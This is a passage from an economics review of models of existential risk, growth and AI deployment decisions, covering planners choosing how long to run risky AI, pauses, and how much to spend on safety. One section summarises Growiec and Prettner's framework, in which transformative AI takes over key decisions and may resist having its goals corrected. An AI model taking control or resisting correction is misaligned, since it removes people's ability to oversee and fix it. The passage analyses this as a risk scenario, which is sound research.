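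Now suppose all the danger comes from the steps. The one-off hazard is 0.02 for the step to the lowest level, 0.10 for the step to the middle level and 0.04 for the step to the highest level, which also adds up to 0.16. Doubling the speed doubles the danger in an average year and halves the number of years, so the total stays the same.

Hurrying might also make each step more dangerous. If doubling the speed doubles the hazard of every step, the total rises to 0.32.

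| Source of danger | Cumulative hazard at ten years per level | At five years per level |
|---|---|---|
| State risk | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Transition risk | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Transition risk that grows with haste | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Under pure transition risk, a society that stops advancing altogether is safe from then on, because it takes no more dangerous steps. Under state risk, a society that stays at the lowest level forever, with an annual hazard of 0.2%, has an 86% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years, and catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate state risk by imagining a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard was perhaps much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and industrialisation again.

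Faster growth also lowers lifetime risk only if there is a safe level to reach. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe will happen eventually, and a temporary burst of growth can't change that. *Book Review*, an online review of the 2020 paper, reports Trammell's use of this point to argue for faster growth even when we don't know how growth affects risk. The argument assumes that growth is more or less inevitable and that it either always raises risk or always lowers it, but we don't know which. If it always raises risk, humanity is doomed at any speed, whereas if it lowers risk, faster growth is safer, so we might as well speed up.

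That argument works only for someone who cares whether the catastrophe ever happens but not when, since anyone who also cares about the timing has a good reason to delay it.

### Willingness to pay for safety

The simple model contains no reason to expect a safe level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner. Technology A sets the most that society could consume, and the planner chooses the fraction x that people actually consume. The rest, 1 − x, is the safety share of income. It includes the output people forgo when a government bans a dangerous process. Consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard is

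δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β greater than α and α greater than 0.

Better technology always raises the hazard if x stays the same. (The letter α here has nothing to do with the α in the 2019 draft.) At first the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard grows along with technology. Later the planner lowers x. Past that point, the planner balances the gain from slightly higher consumption against the extra danger it brings:

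C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v,

where v is the value of civilisation's whole future. With γ above 1, welfare has an upper limit, so v eventually stops growing while the left-hand side keeps shrinking as people get richer. The hazard has to shrink with it. With γ below 1, v grows as fast as the left-hand side, and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. With log utility (γ = 1), the hazard does fall, but so slowly that the total over all time is still infinite. Lasting survival is therefore possible only with γ above 1.

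Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible, and uses γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and 2% annual growth in technology. The hazard is 0.1% today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of lasting survival from today onwards is about 65%. In the 2019 draft, which has the same hazard today, it was 19.3%. Most of the difference comes from how soon the hazard starts to fall, and we can't learn that date from either model.

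In the long run, consumption in this simulation grows 0.8% a year, x falls 1.2% a year and the hazard falls 0.4% a year, halving roughly every 170 years. Three centuries at these rates would cut x to about 3% of its starting value. People would still consume eleven times as much as at the start, but nearly all of what the economy could produce would go to safety. This reallocation would be far larger than any in the history of health spending or regulation.

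Faster growth now lowers cumulative risk because society spends less time at each dangerous level, as before, and also becomes willing to pay for strict safety sooner. Expecting faster growth can even lower the hazard before the growth arrives, because a planner who expects a better future will give up more today to protect it.

The benefit can be modest. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year jump in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. But with the values above, catastrophe would be certain if technology grew only with the fourth power of time. Technology would keep improving for ever, but its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero, and the hazard would fall too slowly to avoid catastrophe.

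The survival result also depends on γ exceeding 1, and most estimates of how the value of life rises with income suggest a lower figure. With γ at 0.58 and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other values unchanged, the hazard in their model settles at about 0.42% a year, four times the 0.1% they assume for today. Civilisation would then last another 240 years on average, compared with 1,000 years if growth stopped and the hazard stayed at 0.1%. They acknowledge, but only briefly, that growth can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when γ is below 1.

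### When speed itself is dangerous

To study transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the pace of technological progress as well as the level of technology. The hazard per year is proportional to the pace raised to a power ζ (zeta), so doubling the pace multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ. If ζ equals 1, running two experiments at once is as dangerous as running them one after the other. Jones assumes ζ equals 1 in both his Russian roulette model and his later model of AI risk.

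If society's safety policy never changes, ζ = 1 is the dividing line. Faster progress lowers cumulative risk when ζ is smaller, raises it when ζ is larger and has no effect when ζ is exactly 1. An optimal policy moves the line. Once the planner has started to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ−1).

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5, so doubling the pace could make each year up to 32 times as dangerous before acceleration did any harm. The limit is this high because the planner responds to a more dangerous year by tightening safety. Before the planner starts spending on safety, the limit is still 1.

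This limit seems too optimistic, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their equation overstates one of the effects behind it. In the model, a single cut in consumption protects against every experiment under way, so running experiments at the same time requires a smaller total sacrifice of consumption. Some protection does work like this. Monitoring waste water for new viruses helps against all dangerous biological research at once. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, so doubling the number of laboratories doubles the equipment needed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner present the model to show that policy can change the effect of speed, and do not claim that faster progress usually makes transitions safer.

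### The growth rate with the lowest risk

In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner asked whether an acceleration lowers the chance that catastrophe ever happens. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they instead ask which rate of technological growth minimizes cumulative risk, and answer that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below it, faster growth improves both consumption and long-run safety. They also argue more directly against earlier models in which a society that stops growing is perfectly safe.

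The new paper also weighs state risk against transition risk. The 2024 paper mostly studied them separately, and in its transition-risk model complete stagnation was the safest path. In the new paper, the safest growth rate is finite if hurrying makes experiments disproportionately dangerous, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. Web Smith, who writes a business newsletter, quotes this result in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

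To see why, suppose in the earlier example that, at today's speed, state risk contributes 0.16 to the cumulative hazard and transition risk contributes 0.04. Doubling the speed halves the contribution of state risk and doubles that of transition risk.

| Speed compared with today | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Same | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
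| Double | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Four times | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The safest speed here is twice today's. As speed approaches zero, the time spent at each dangerous level grows without limit, so any state risk eventually outweighs the danger of moving to the next one.

However, the safest growth rate may be positive but still lower than today's. If state risk contributed only 0.01 at today's speed instead of 0.16, the safest speed would be half of today's. The result does not establish Smith's claim that slowing down usually makes civilisation less likely to survive. Whether it does depends on how the danger from existing technology compares with the danger from hurrying, and nobody has measured either.

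### Whether danger follows consumption or technology

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the original model because it ties danger to consumption. In the 2019 hazard formula, people become safer partly by consuming less than they could. But an engineered virus is just as deadly in a frugal society. If danger comes from what people know how to do, consuming less may not remove it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention this criticism and believe that their newer model withstands it. In that model, the hazard rises directly with technology, and people give up consumption to pay for protection or to comply with bans. This answers the objection about the source of danger. The questionable part is now the assumption that β is greater than α, which means that a society that froze its living standards and put all further gains into safety could always make itself safer.

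This condition seems plausible for natural pandemics, since better technology also provides vaccines and early detection. It is less obvious for a technology that would let one hostile group kill everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner impose the condition because without it catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, so the speed of growth makes no difference. As in the 2019 draft, they study the case in which survival is possible but don't show that we are in it. Thorstad's wider complaint, that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without defending it strongly, therefore still has force.

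Alex Holness-Tofts and Ben Snodin examined the original paper in a series of three posts, and Snodin wrote the critique. In *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, Holness-Tofts recommends simple, abstract models that capture the most important behaviour without depending on one particular mechanism. The 2019 hazard formula combines specific assumptions about research, population and taste, and the survival result depends on all of them. The simple model at the start of the 2024 paper is much closer to this recommendation. It needs no theory of consumption, but it can't be used to determine whether a safe future exists.

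### Safety that takes time

In all these results, growth speeds up everything together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can go wrong when it doesn't. The hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor, which falls with the inverse square of time as institutions learn, however fast technology grows. If technology grows with the square root of time, the cumulative hazard is 2, which leaves about a 14% chance of survival. If technology grows with time to the power of 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain, even though this is state risk.

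*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the same accounting to a single AI company. Slowing down prolongs the danger from existing models and leaves the danger of each advance unchanged, so a delay only makes things worse. But Gan also allows safety research to build up knowledge that protects every later model, and a company that pauses can put more of its computing power into that research. The delay can then offset the danger it adds if the research is productive enough.

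Speeding up AI would also differ from the balanced acceleration that Trammell and Aschenbrenner have in mind, because it would advance one technology and perhaps leave behind the institutions that control it. They say that favouring vaccines over tools for engineering pathogens may do more for safety than changing the speed of all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly argues that if AI that transforms the economy could arrive soon, a few years in which protective technologies advance ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

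Another doubt is where we are on the curve. *Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner's popular account of his model in Works in Progress, marks our possible position with a dot. A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* asked what would follow if the dot belonged further left, with most of the danger still ahead. Rushing towards a high peak would then look much less attractive.

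In the model, the position of the dot doesn't matter to someone who considers the whole future, because standing still eventually makes catastrophe certain. In the 2024 simulation, the growing society faces a cumulative hazard of about 0.43 from today onwards. A society that stood still at today's hazard of 0.1% a year would take about 430 years to accumulate as much. On risk alone, people who care mainly about their children and grandchildren could reasonably prefer to stand still. The case for speed depends on caring about the very distant future, though the planner in the model discounts that future heavily.

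### If policy does not respond to wealth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the planner always buys the right amount of safety, given its preferences. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual spending to reduce existential risk is far below this level even if we discount the future at conventional rates.

If society never spends anything on safety, the hazard in the 2024 model grows with technology. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and grows by 2% annually, the chance that humanity has been destroyed reaches 50% after about 135 years. It reaches that point after about 84 years if technology grows at 4% a year, and after about 690 years if technology stops advancing today. Catastrophe is eventually certain in all three cases, but growth brings it forward by centuries.

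| Result | If policy responds optimally | If policy never responds |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent stagnation with any state risk ends in catastrophe | Holds | Holds |
| Faster passage through the same levels lowers cumulative state risk | Holds if γ is above 1 | Holds only if later technology is safer in itself |
| The hazard rises and then falls towards zero | Holds if γ is above 1 and protection can keep up | Fails, unless later technology is safer in itself |
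| Faster progress lowers cumulative transition risk | Often, once safety spending has begun | Only if ζ is below 1 |

Spending a fixed share on safety is less dangerous than spending nothing, and in Aschenbrenner's original model it is enough to keep the hazard from growing if ε is below β. If ε is above β, as he thinks likely, the hazard grows without limit under a fixed share, and faster economic growth makes it rise sooner.

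Reality probably lies between the two columns. Rich countries regulate dangerous technologies more than they once did, but they often act late. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing technology down lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of reaching a richer and more careful society sooner. They find this unlikely in general. It seems more likely for a technology that could become dangerous within a few years, because the planner in their model has decades or centuries to get rich and respond.

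They also warn against reading their paper as a case against regulation. In their model, growth improves safety largely because it leads society to regulate severely sooner. A government that used the Kuznets curve as a reason to leave dangerous technologies alone would therefore remove the regulation that makes the curve turn down.

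## Planner models of whether to use risky AI

Advanced AI may give society much less time to respond than the planner has in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Society may also face a starker choice between using a technology that could make everyone rich but could also kill everyone, and not using it at all. In models of this choice, the largest extinction risk a planner would accept ranges from about 2% to 97%. Most of the spread comes from assumptions about how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer, whether AI would lengthen lives, whose lives count, and whether society can learn about the danger before it is too late, rather than from how dangerous AI is.

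### How long to run the AI

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at rate g while it runs and carries a yearly hazard of extinction, δ. The planner chooses how many years, T, to run it. The figures below come from the working paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*. Expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT))/ρ.

The first factor is the probability that humanity survives. N is the number of people, ρ is the discount rate, and c₀e^(gT) is what each survivor consumes every year from then on. One simplification is that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once.

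As in Jones's earlier Russian roulette model, the planner stops once life has become too valuable to risk for more growth:

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. N and ρ cancel because they scale the benefit of growth and the cost of extinction equally. A planner who cares a great deal about later generations would therefore run the AI for exactly as long as an impatient one.

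Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, six times what an average American consumes in a year. He assumes that AI brings growth of 10% a year, five times the historical American rate, and tries hazards of 1% and 2%, which he says are "completely made up". With a 1% hazard, the ratio of growth to hazard, g/δ, is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life, now worth six years' consumption, is worth ten.

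| Curvature | Years the AI runs | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 | 67% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 96% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 98% |

With log utility (γ = 1), the planner keeps using the risky AI until consumption has grown 55-fold, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way, because the value of a life-year rises slowly. With γ = 2, the planner stops using it once consumption has risen by 57%.

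If the hazard is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on, whichever of the three values γ takes. The planner uses the AI only if the hazard is below about 1.7% a year. With log utility, a small change in the hazard moves the planner from using AI for forty years to never using it, and nobody knows the hazard nearly that precisely.

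Under the rule, the acceptable hazard also differs between rich and poor. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a life-year at 2.5 years' consumption and would accept a hazard of up to 4% a year. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. Jones points out that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble than Americans, and a planner who looks only at average consumption misses this conflict.

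Estimates of how the value of life rises with income mostly point to a γ below 1, a case Jones leaves aside. For example, an income elasticity of 0.8 gives a γ of about 0.63 when a life-year is worth six years' consumption. With a 1% hazard, the planner then never turns the AI off, because a life-year never becomes worth ten years' consumption. Extinction is eventually certain, but consumption grows fast enough to outweigh the shrinking chance of surviving to enjoy it. Hardly anyone would accept this as advice, which suggests that the formula is unreliable at levels of wealth far above those at which anyone has measured the value of life.

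When the planner turns the AI off in this model, growth stops. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Houlden (2024) lets consumption grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the danger over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, and in some other cases no longer uses it at all.

A calculation with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2% shows why. In the original model, the first year of AI brings a gain of 5 units of welfare and an expected loss of 3. If consumption would grow by 2% even without AI, the gain falls to 2, because people will already be richer and need the extra growth less. The expected loss rises to about 3.3, because the future at stake is better.

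### One gamble, and the limit on what wealth can buy

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly hazard with a single gamble. Adopting the AI either kills everyone, with some probability, or makes growth permanently faster. The planner adopts it if that probability is below a cutoff.

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner discounts the future by a further 1% a year, after allowing for births. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, a year's utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7.

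If everyone had infinite consumption from the start, the future would be worth 7 divided by the combined rate of 2%, or 350. It is worth 325 with ordinary growth and 341.7 with 10% growth. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, which means the risk of extinction must be below about 4.9%.

An immediate leap to infinite consumption, which economists call a singularity, would raise the cutoff only to 7.1%. This is because people in this model already have six-sevenths of all the utility they could get from wealth, and they will slowly gain much of the rest through ordinary growth. With γ = 3, the cutoff is 1.9% for fast growth and 2.6% for a singularity.

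The cutoff is much higher when γ is close to 1. At γ = 1.01, it is 35% for fast growth and 93% for a singularity. With γ at 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, which is understandable but isn't evidence about γ, and he notes that economists mostly use a γ above 1.

The ceiling may also not be fixed. Houlden relays Philip Trammell's objection that new products change what money can buy. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cutoff for fast growth would rise from 4.9% to 17%. This planner would value that seemingly modest increase in the ceiling more than unlimited amounts of what people enjoy now.

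### Growth that depends on giving up control

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner examine where the growth and the danger would come from. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider transformative AI, meaning AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. They ask whether it arrives (with probability p₁), whether it then takes over the most important decisions (p₂), whether its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and, if they don't, whether it later resists having its goals corrected (p₄). The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

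p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the probability of doom is 19%. In another illustration, AI is certain to arrive and 80% likely to take over, but only 10% likely to have bad goals and 10% likely to resist correction, which makes the probability of doom 15%. These probabilities of doom are similar, but the chance of an AI takeover that goes well is 6% in the first case and 65% in the second. A planner therefore needs to know more than the probability of doom that experts often quote.

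Growiec and Prettner argue that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. After a takeover, growth could approach 20% to 30% a year, the rate at which computing power has historically increased. Under human control, AI would bring a smaller boost to growth and, in their scheme, no existential risk.

Jones's choice does not include this intermediate option, and adding it makes the gamble less attractive. In the example with γ = 2, if AI under human control raises growth from 2% to 4%, the highest risk the planner would accept for an immediate singularity falls from 7.1% to 4.8%.

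Jones assumes that people who survive the launch of AI remain safe from it, whereas Growiec and Prettner allow for an AI that starts out friendly and later does lethal harm that nobody can correct. The possibility of later harm matters a great deal when utility has an upper limit. With Jones's numbers and γ = 2, a lasting hazard of just over 0.15% a year would make even a singularity worse than having no AI.

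Growiec and Prettner find that, with what they consider realistic risk aversion, a planner would pay a lot to prevent extinction and might refuse to develop the AI if some risk remained. The exception is unbounded utility, though even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety. They also conclude that the world currently invests far too little in AI safety. That conclusion depends on how much people spend now and how much danger extra spending would remove.

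### Longer lives

A successful AI might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The cutoffs rise sharply:

| Curvature | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Singularity, same death rate | Singularity, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
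| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Extra years of life do not lose their value in the way that extra consumption does. As Jones puts it, longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". If people's quality of life stays the same and only its length changes, the cutoff is

1 − (r + m₁)/(r + m₀),

where r is the discount rate and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates without and with AI. Jones's assumptions give 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Faster growth adds only a few percentage points to this when γ is 2 or 3.

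The same formula explains the most permissive conclusion in this literature. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who are already alive (a person-affecting view). He compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone were below 97%. If it added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

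| Assumptions (longer lives only) | Discount rate | Death rate without AI | Death rate with AI | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Same, with more weight on the future | −0.45% | 1% | 0.5% | 91% |
| Remaining life rises from 40 to 1,400 years | 0% | 2.5% | 0.07% | 97% |
| Same, with ordinary discounting | 3% | 2.5% | 0.07% | 44% |
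| Remaining life rises from 40 to 60 years | 0% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 33% |

The 97% figure depends on very long lives and on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. Discounting at 3% cuts it by more than half.

All these figures assume that a successful AI is sure to lengthen lives. If there were only an even chance that it halved the death rate, Jones's 25% would fall to 14%. The comparison also depends on what medicine could do without dangerous AI. Bostrom notes that specialised or less advanced AI might produce effective treatments for ageing, which would give people good reason to wait much longer for superintelligence.

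### Future people

Jones finds that a planner who cares more about the future is more careful if AI does not reduce mortality. When he lowers the discount rate until it is slightly negative after allowing for births, the cutoff for a singularity with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91%.

Much of this jump comes from population growth. The planner adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and because the birth rate stays the same, fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who doesn't discount the future would then accept a risk of up to 50%. Houlden extends this reasoning to the model with a yearly hazard. If the population growth rate with AI is at least as high as the hazard rate, the planner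 should always run AI for another year.

These conclusions follow from giving an additional person the same weight as an existing one, which many people would not do. Jones also assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

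Counting future people affects the decision about when to launch differently. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk that accumulates while humanity waits. The planner should keep waiting while another year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than the year's background risk lowers it.

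Suppose that launching AI today carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and that safety work lowers this risk by 10% a year. A planner who cares only about humanity's survival might count a background risk of 0.1% a year, and should then wait about 16 years, until the launch risk has fallen to 1%. A planner who cares only about people now alive also counts ordinary deaths, about 2.5% a year if people have 40 years left on average. This planner should launch today, because the risk is already below their threshold of roughly 20%.

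The two decision-makers agree on all the facts, but one would accept twenty times as much risk as the other. One gives great weight to the people who will die of old age while humanity waits, and the other gives them almost none.

Bostrom's results fit this pattern. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best choice for people now alive is to launch immediately at a starting risk of 5%, wait eight months at 20%, and wait more than nine years at 50%. An early launch is also favoured when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because further waiting soon becomes unnecessary. The old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait further.

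Bostrom says that an overall judgement would also depend on other important factors, and he left the perspective that includes future generations for later work. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to quote the calculation as support for acceleration, even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The commenter's concern seems right about the 97% figure, which is easy to quote but does not measure what humanity as a whole would lose.

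### Pausing and learning

Delaying AI is useful only if something improves in the meantime. Jones mentions that society might delay AI until safety work had lowered the risk, but his model leaves this out (his 2025 paper is about how much to spend on such work). Houlden adds a six-month pause to the model with a yearly hazard. He assumes that AI brings 30% growth and that the pause lowers the annual hazard from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%.

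The planner always runs the AI for longer after the pause, because the AI is then safer. But the pause also delays the benefits, and in most of the cases Houlden tried, the loss from delay was larger than the gain from safety. The pause raised welfare only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was also low or the hazard fell by the full tenth. The effects ranged from a gain of 3.27% of the value of the future to losses of around 0.4%.

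Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10% or 20% each year. At the 10% rate, a 5-year pause lowers the hazard from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. The original post concluded that the planner would pause only if safety progress was fast and either curvature or the discount rate was low.

In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind this result. The code searched for a local optimum instead of the best pause overall, so it could stop at "no pause" when a short pause would make things worse but a longer one would make them better. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal in more cases, though the post still shows the old table. The original conclusion that a planner should rarely pause is therefore too strong.

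In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can adopt a new technology that is more productive but may turn out to be harmful. Unlike Houlden's planner, who knows exactly how dangerous the AI is, their planner has to find out.

People can learn how dangerous a technology is as time passes. Suppose they think it equally likely that a technology is harmless or that it has a 20% chance each year of causing a disaster. If five years pass without one, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50% to about 25%. If society could undo any damage, it could adopt the technology at once and withdraw it if it caused harm. But when some of the damage is irreversible, it makes sense to wait until more is known.

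Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best path of adoption is gradual and typically convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. In their appendix, a threshold for potential damage changes over time. Sectors where a failure would do little harm can adopt first, and riskier ones follow as confidence grows.

They also find that faster technological progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because rapid improvement then also increases the harm it can do. In Jones's model, by contrast, a higher growth rate always makes the planner willing to let consumption rise further before stopping.

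Gradual adoption works best for disasters that a society can survive and learn from. Growiec and Prettner argue that a takeover by misaligned AI allows no trial and error, because people could not switch the AI off afterwards. Society would then have to learn about the risk from tests before launch.

Bostrom models such tests by assuming that researchers make rapid progress on safety once they can study the finished system, with the risk falling at 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year for the next year. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause before using it widely. If development would normally take five years and the initial risk is 20%, people now alive would ideally skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years. The pause lasts exactly as long as the rapid progress, so this advice depends on the assumption that such progress will occur.

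The system takes a pass-or-fail test each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail, but the tests don't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, the tests delay the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they bring the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. The planner is better off in both because some safer systems no longer have to wait and some more dangerous ones wait longer.

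### One decision-maker

In all these benchmark problems, a single decision-maker controls the technology, so when the planner turns the AI off, it stays off everywhere. If three developers were running such systems and one stopped after the 4.5 years that Jones's planner chooses at γ = 2, the other two could continue. The developer that stopped would give up its gains, and everyone would still face the danger from the other two.

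Bostrom writes that "Nobody has full control over AGI timelines", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He expects competition to largely determine how fast companies reach AGI, and thinks company leaders or governments may have more say over a pause afterwards. His tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to delay the launch when a system fails them.

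Acemoglu and Lensman compare the planner with private firms. Firms that bear only part of the damage they cause adopt the technology inefficiently because they have less reason than the planner to hold back. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough. For example, a tax high enough to keep an unproven system out of power stations could also keep it out of translation services, where mistakes matter much less.

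Even an actor who fears death as much as anyone may take too much risk. Binder finds that selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole, and warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. If a new technique cuts the risk from 30% to 20%, the actor in the earlier example, who launches once the risk falls to 20%, launches today instead of waiting. Humanity then faces a 20% chance of extinction this year. A planner acting for humanity's long-term survival would have used the same technique but kept waiting until the risk fell to 1%.

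## Calibrated estimates of how much to spend on reducing AI risk

In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes AI will arrive and asks how much the United States should spend to make it safer. His main answer is 15.8% of national output every year for ten years, nearly as much as Americans spend on health care. But this figure appears to count only one year of the cost. Counting all ten years lowers the best level of spending to zero at the 1% risk he assumes, though it would still be large at the 5% or 10% risk that AI researchers typically give.

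### The two-period problem

The first period of Jones's model lasts ten years in the main case. During it, people divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of it, either everyone dies, with probability δ(x), or people live out the rest of their lives, which are worth V in units of welfare. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

and β is the discount factor.

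Another dollar of safety costs u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. It lowers the probability of extinction by −δ′(x), and survival is worth βV. At the best level of spending, the cost and the gain are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c)c gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, so the left-hand side is safety spending as a fraction of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life as a multiple of consumption.

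Jones's first estimate uses round numbers, an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. It values a life at $10 million, about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. Multiplying the elasticity, the risk and 180 gives 1.8%, so safety spending should be nearly 2% of output. In slides from July 2025, Jones reaches the same 1.8% with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, but nobody has measured the elasticity or the risk.

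The formula also doesn't determine spending by itself, because the elasticity and the remaining risk both depend on how much people spend. To calculate spending, Jones needs to specify how money reduces risk.

### How much risk money removes

Jones assumes that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx),

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything and φ is the fraction of it that money can remove. N is the number of people, each of whom spends x, and α measures how effective their spending is. However much they spend, a risk of (1 − φ)δ₀ remains.

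In the main case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending a full year's output, spread over the ten years, halves the removable part. This lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's output would lower it to 0.625%, so each further reduction costs more.

The remaining inputs are a γ of 2, a discount rate of 1% a year and a life worth $10 million. Jones considers a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, who will have only 30 left when the danger comes. He therefore reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million, which after discounting is about 120 years' consumption.

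With this risk function, the condition for the best level of spending becomes

e^(αNx) = αNφδ₀ × βV/u′(c).

If income is 1, αN is 6.93 and the right-hand side works out at 4.23 × (1 − x)². At x = 0.158 both sides are about 3, which gives the safety share of 15.8%. Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Case | Best safety share, each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
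| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
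| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the optimal share, because people then need less money to remove most of the danger. This happens when spending a year's output would remove 80% of the removable risk. In the last case, Jones adds a future population as large as today's and values each member's life at twice that of a 40-year-old today, since future people would have their whole lives ahead of them. Even this limited concern for the future nearly doubles the optimal share.

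Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range in which every value was equally likely. The initial risk lay between 0% and 2%, the removable fraction between 0% and 100%, the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million, and the time until the danger between 5 and 20 years. Spending a year's output removed between 0% and 99% of the removable risk.

| Simulations | Mean safety share | Share is zero | Share is at least 1% |
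|---|---|---|---|
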